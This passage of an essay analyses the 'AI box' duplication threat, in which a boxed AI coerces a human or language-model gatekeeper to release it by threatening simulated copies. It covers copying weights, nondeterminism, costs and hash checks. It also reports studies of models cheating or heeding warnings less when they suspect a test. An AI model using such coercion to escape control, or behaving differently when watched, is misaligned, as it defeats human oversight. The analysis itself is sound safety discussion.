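If fear of being one kind of copy can make Dave give in, fear of being another kind could give him a reason to refuse. Elga's brain race begins with Dr. Evil's plan to fill his battlestation with brains that would suffer if he surrendered. A referee objected that Dr. Evil knows about the brains only because he remembers installing them, and that if he trusts that memory, he should also trust that he isn't one of them. Elga again answers that the memories show what Dr. Evil did, but not who is remembering it.

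Online discussions of Armstrong's story also include a promise to reward copies who refuse, like the one Dave's employers might make. In this case, the gatekeeper himself promises that once he has a powerful and friendly AI, he will have it simulate the same conversation an enormous number of times, and will give every copy who refuses a surprise party followed by a blissful life.

Suppose that if they refuse, N copies will each suffer a harm h and D other copies will each receive a benefit g. If Dave is certain of both and cares only about himself, he should refuse whenever D × g + c is greater than N × h, where c is again the harm the original suffers by giving in. This inequality isn't from a published source. If a thousand years of torture is ten times as bad as a thousand years of bliss is good, the defenders need to run about ten copies for every copy the AI runs.

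When Dave doubts both promises, he replaces N and D in the weighted formula with the numbers of copies he expects, so promising more copies still helps. Under the unweighted formula, large numbers hardly matter. If he thinks each promise is unlikely to be kept, he mainly compares how likely they are, and a promise of a billion copies affects him little more than a promise of a thousand.

The defenders also have a commitment problem. Once Dave has refused and the danger has passed, they have no further need to run the copies, just as the AI has no need to punish copies. They would also need the ability to copy Dave, and they would have to put each copy through the same frightening afternoon.

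The proposal assumes that someone who expects to run simulations has reason to think he is in one. Greene argues in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that if we believe our civilisation will run many simulations of its ancestors, we should believe we are probably in one now. Thomas denies that *discovering* many simulations must raise the odds that we are simulated. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper explains that most simulations probably don't contain simulations of their own, so finding a laboratory that really is running billions of them could be evidence that we aren't.

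This suggests that Dave's employers may do better with a promise than with a demonstration. If Dave could inspect a working laboratory full of his copies, he would have some reason to think he was the original, because an AI simulating him would be unlikely to simulate all of them as well. A promise would give him no such reason, because a copy could hear it just as easily as the original.

### Do the claims cancel out?

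A colleague of Dave's could shout through the door that she is running two million copies of him and will reward the ones who refuse. She has no more proof than the AI does. It may seem that the two claims cancel, so Dave can ignore both. The same argument could even work without the colleague, since for every AI that tortures copies who refuse, Dave can imagine one that tortures copies who open the box.

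The claims cancel out only if the expected harm is the same on both sides, and Dave's ignorance doesn't make it the same. Suppose he expects 1.1 copies who will suffer if they refuse and 1.0 who will suffer equally if they give in. On the weighted formula, the difference of 0.1 is still enough to make him surrender if the torture is more than ten times as bad as surrender. Slight evidence in either direction could determine his choice, so he has to ask who could run copies of him and why they would want to.

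Dave can't learn anything from the numbers in the claims, because either speaker could just as easily have named a larger one. The colleague probably has no means of copying anyone, so her claim should count for very little. But the company that built the AI may have far more hardware than it put in the box, as well as years of Dave's messages. It also has a good reason to simulate this conversation, because the simulation could show whether its gatekeepers can resist a threat. It wouldn't need to announce the test, and doing so would spoil the result. If Dave takes seriously the idea that he is a copy, he should consider that he may be one of the company's. In that case, he would fail the test by opening the box, and the AI wouldn't punish him for refusing.

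## What changes when the target is itself a computer program?

Suppose Dave's employers replace him with a language model. The new gatekeeper reads the boxed AI's messages and can open the box by writing a command. The boxed AI threatens to copy the gatekeeper and mistreat every copy that refuses to open the box. The gatekeeper is already a set of files, so carrying out the threat wouldn't require a brain scan or a model of anyone's biology.

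### What there is to copy

A language model takes the text so far and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Apart from the software and its settings, three things determine what the gatekeeper will do next. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and they are the same in every conversation. The context is the text so far, including any instructions from the operators. The random seed is the number the software uses to generate its random choices. Anyone who has all three can restart the gatekeeper from the moment it read the threat.

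The boxed AI may be able to get the gatekeeper's weights. If the gatekeeper is an open-weight model, anyone can download it. If the operators use one instance of a model to guard another, the gatekeeper and the boxed AI have the same weights. The AI may not be able to see the operators' instructions to the gatekeeper, but it could guess them. A copy with plausible but wrong instructions would be no more suspicious than a copy of Dave who remembers a green front door.

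The threatener must also simulate the copy's surroundings. If the gatekeeper only exchanges text, a recording of that text is enough to recreate everything it has seen, including any genuine digital signatures. But if a copy does something the original didn't, such as searching a database, the threatener has to invent the result. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that, in tests built from real, anonymised conversations, a model may detect that the situation is artificial if the simulated replies from its tools are inconsistent.

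### Why identical programs can diverge

A seed fixes the random choices, but as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, it doesn't remove small numerical differences between runs. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, because the 0.1 disappears in the rounding, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1.

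Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes asking a model 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman", with the software set to always pick the most probable token. The model gave 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The answers differed because the number of requests the server handled together varied, which changed the order in which it added numbers. When the researchers fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, their method took 42 seconds instead of 26.

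Changing the hardware has a similar effect. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and number of simultaneous requests. In one run, a model gave the next word a 49.75% chance of being "know" and a 43.91% chance of being "have". In another, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the answers diverged. Using more precise 32-bit arithmetic almost eliminated the differences in accuracy between runs.

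Exact copying across different chips is also becoming practical. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, fixed the order of the additions in a model's linear layers, which do most of its arithmetic. In their tests, these layers gave identical results on three generations of Nvidia chips, though other parts of the model could still differ. The researchers also found that one model's instructions included the current date, so when tests ran past midnight, the changed input looked like a difference between chips.

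Noise separated two runs of the simulated rat cortex almost at once, whereas rounding errors in a language model usually have little effect until two tokens are almost equally probable. However, a gatekeeper that writes thousands of words of reasoning before deciding will reach many such points. Like Dave, it couldn't tell from the resulting differences whether it was the original.

If the threatener reproduces every calculation exactly, all the copies will make the same decision as the original. A gatekeeper that knows this has a stronger reason than Dave had to count the full harm of opening the box. If it does, the number of copies hardly matters. The threatener also needs only one run to learn whether the threat will work.

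### What the copies cost

By an informal 2026 estimate, the 20,000 H100s needed for one human emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 instances of a frontier model, at 8 to 16 chips each. If later models need 100 chips or more, the number falls to about 200 or fewer. The table compares the two kinds of target, and its language-model figures assume a trillion one-byte weights and a price of $10 to $30 per million tokens. The calculations don't come from a published source.

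| | Full emulation of a person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed for a copy | 2.7 petabytes | About 1 terabyte |
| Time to move it at a gigabit per second | 250 days | 2.2 hours |
| H100s for one running instance | 20,000 | 8 to 16 |
| Cost of a thousand subjective years | $70 billion | $4 million to $13 million |

The box with 100,000 H100s could run five emulations at once, or 6,250 to 12,500 instances of the model. Each instance can handle many conversations at the same time. If it handles 32, the AI can run 200,000 to 400,000 copies of the gatekeeper at once and get through three million in 15 batches or fewer. If each copy writes 1,000 tokens before deciding, generating those tokens costs $30,000 to $90,000 for all three million copies. Armstrong's "several million" copies are therefore realistic for this kind of target.

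Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks that AI can already do. The estimate comes from comparing the number of tokens that AI models process in a day with the number a human worker effectively reads, thinks and writes. It measures work done, so it doesn't translate directly into a number of copies.

AI 2027 forecasts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. At that speed, a thousand subjective years would take 20 years.

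A thousand-year punishment would still be hard for the threatener to carry out. In the forecast, 500 words a second is 50 times human speed, so a thousand subjective years comes to about 315 billion words. If the model's context holds a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, it would fill up after 21 subjective hours. The threatener would have to add another kind of memory, or the copy would lose track of almost everything that had happened to it. Even at the table's lower price, punishing three million copies for a thousand years each would cost more than $12 trillion.

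### What the gatekeeper can check

Dave could not tell from a proof that program P ran whether P simulated him. The gatekeeper can check whether P is a copy of itself by comparing hashes. If the hash of P's weights matches the hash of its own, P is the same model. It can also compare contexts this way, using a single hash of the whole conversation. The threatener might have copied the hash of the weights without having the weights themselves, but the operators could ask the threatener for a few thousand randomly chosen weights. The proofs designed for language models would also work directly on the copies, although they require hundreds of times as much computation as running the model.

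But a language model can't read its own weights. It has to get their hash from a separate program, as text in its context, and whoever controls that text can show it a false match. Dave's copies could be deceived in the same way, but Dave himself had a real computer on his desk. A language model gatekeeper depends entirely on the software around it even when it is the original, so anyone who controls that software can deceive the original too. A "proof accepted" message would then not even be evidence that copies existed.

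In Armstrong's setup, the boxed AI writes only its own messages, and the operators control everything else the original sees. The original can therefore trust its tools unless the AI has broken into them. A model that a stranger downloads and runs on his own machine has no such protection.

### Test or real use?

Companies routinely test language models in invented situations to see what they will do, whereas Dave had to imagine somebody simulating his afternoon. The models often recognize these tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

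For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed these to 12 models and asked questions such as whether the interaction served a real need or assessed the model. Each model's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

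The models were better at ranking the records than at judging each one individually. In a separate experiment, six models assessed real coding sessions, and about half of their answers labelled the sessions as tests. The question mentioned testing, which may have biased the answers toward that label. Li and colleagues also point out that nobody has checked whether models answer such questions honestly.

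Another way to measure evaluation awareness is to read what a model writes while it works. Infobae describes an OpenAI study from November 2026, by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, that compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in roughly similar real coding work. In 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs, the models wrote that they were being tested, but they also wrote this in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases. They respected warnings 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points less often in the test than in real use.

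Models' success depended heavily on what they thought the test was for. Those that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded in 61.3% of runs, compared with 22.8% for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. A gatekeeper that suspects a test could therefore still open the box if it decides that the test is about kindness to suffering copies, or that its actions will have no real consequences.

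Some models treat a situation as a test without writing that down, so researchers also examine their internal states. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports results from Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each record, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that treating the situation as a test had affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of records, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't say how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

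In a small experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The previous version's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. OpenAI's models show a similar trend. In a report quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

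These models are judging what kind of situation they are in, not whether they are copies of a particular original. A test can use an invented conversation, in which case there is no original. Models also detect tests by noticing how they differ from real use, whereas a duplication threat depends on there being no noticeable difference. None of these studies involved threatening a model with harm to its copies. They do show that doubts about whether a situation is real can already accompany large changes in a model's behavior.

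In written principles quoted by cheema, Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and says it is "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real". A gatekeeper that followed this advice would, like the conscientious Dave, give full weight to the harm of releasing the AI.

### Uploaded people

An uploaded person is a brain emulation that carries on someone's life. Somebody has already worked out how to scan and simulate the brain, so a thief needs only the file and enough hardware. Running a copy is still expensive, but a single copy is enough to create serious doubt. The upload also can't use Dave's argument that a fatal scan can't have happened yet.

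In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy in which employers copy the most productive emulations many times and make short-lived copies, called spurs, to do single tasks. An emulation in that world would routinely wonder which copy it was. It would be much less surprised than Dave to hear of another copy, and would initially assign a far higher probability to the threat being true.

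The number of people who could make such threats would depend largely on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their rights to computing time, and more destabilising if computing time were easy to steal. To threaten an upload, a thief would need to steal the person's file and, unless he was very rich, the computing time to run it. They also think sharing the technology openly would make it safer if the computers running emulations could be kept secure, but might make it more dangerous if they couldn't.

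### Access, bluffing and interests

Operators can make copying harder by keeping the gatekeeper's weights secret and by using different models for the gatekeeper and the boxed AI. An upload's file is so large that it would be difficult to steal unnoticed, but someone could steal a language model's overnight. A threatener without the file can still bluff, and has the same reasons to bluff as it had with Dave, unless the operators ask for evidence.

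The threat also depends on whether the gatekeeper is conscious. If it isn't, its copies aren't either, and nobody suffers. If it is, an exact copy on the same kind of hardware should be conscious too, whether consciousness depends on computation or on the physical structure of the chips. A conscious program therefore can't hope, as Dave could, that software feels nothing.

The threatener could delete copies of the gatekeeper, retrain them or make them read abuse for days, but nobody knows whether any of this would harm a language model, even a conscious one. The gatekeeper might give in anyway, because it learned from human writing, in which frightened people often do.

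A program might also have goals without caring what happens to itself. Suppose the gatekeeper wants only to keep the real box shut. If it is a copy, its answer can't open that box, and if it is the original, giving in would defeat its only purpose. So it should refuse, however likely it is to be a copy.
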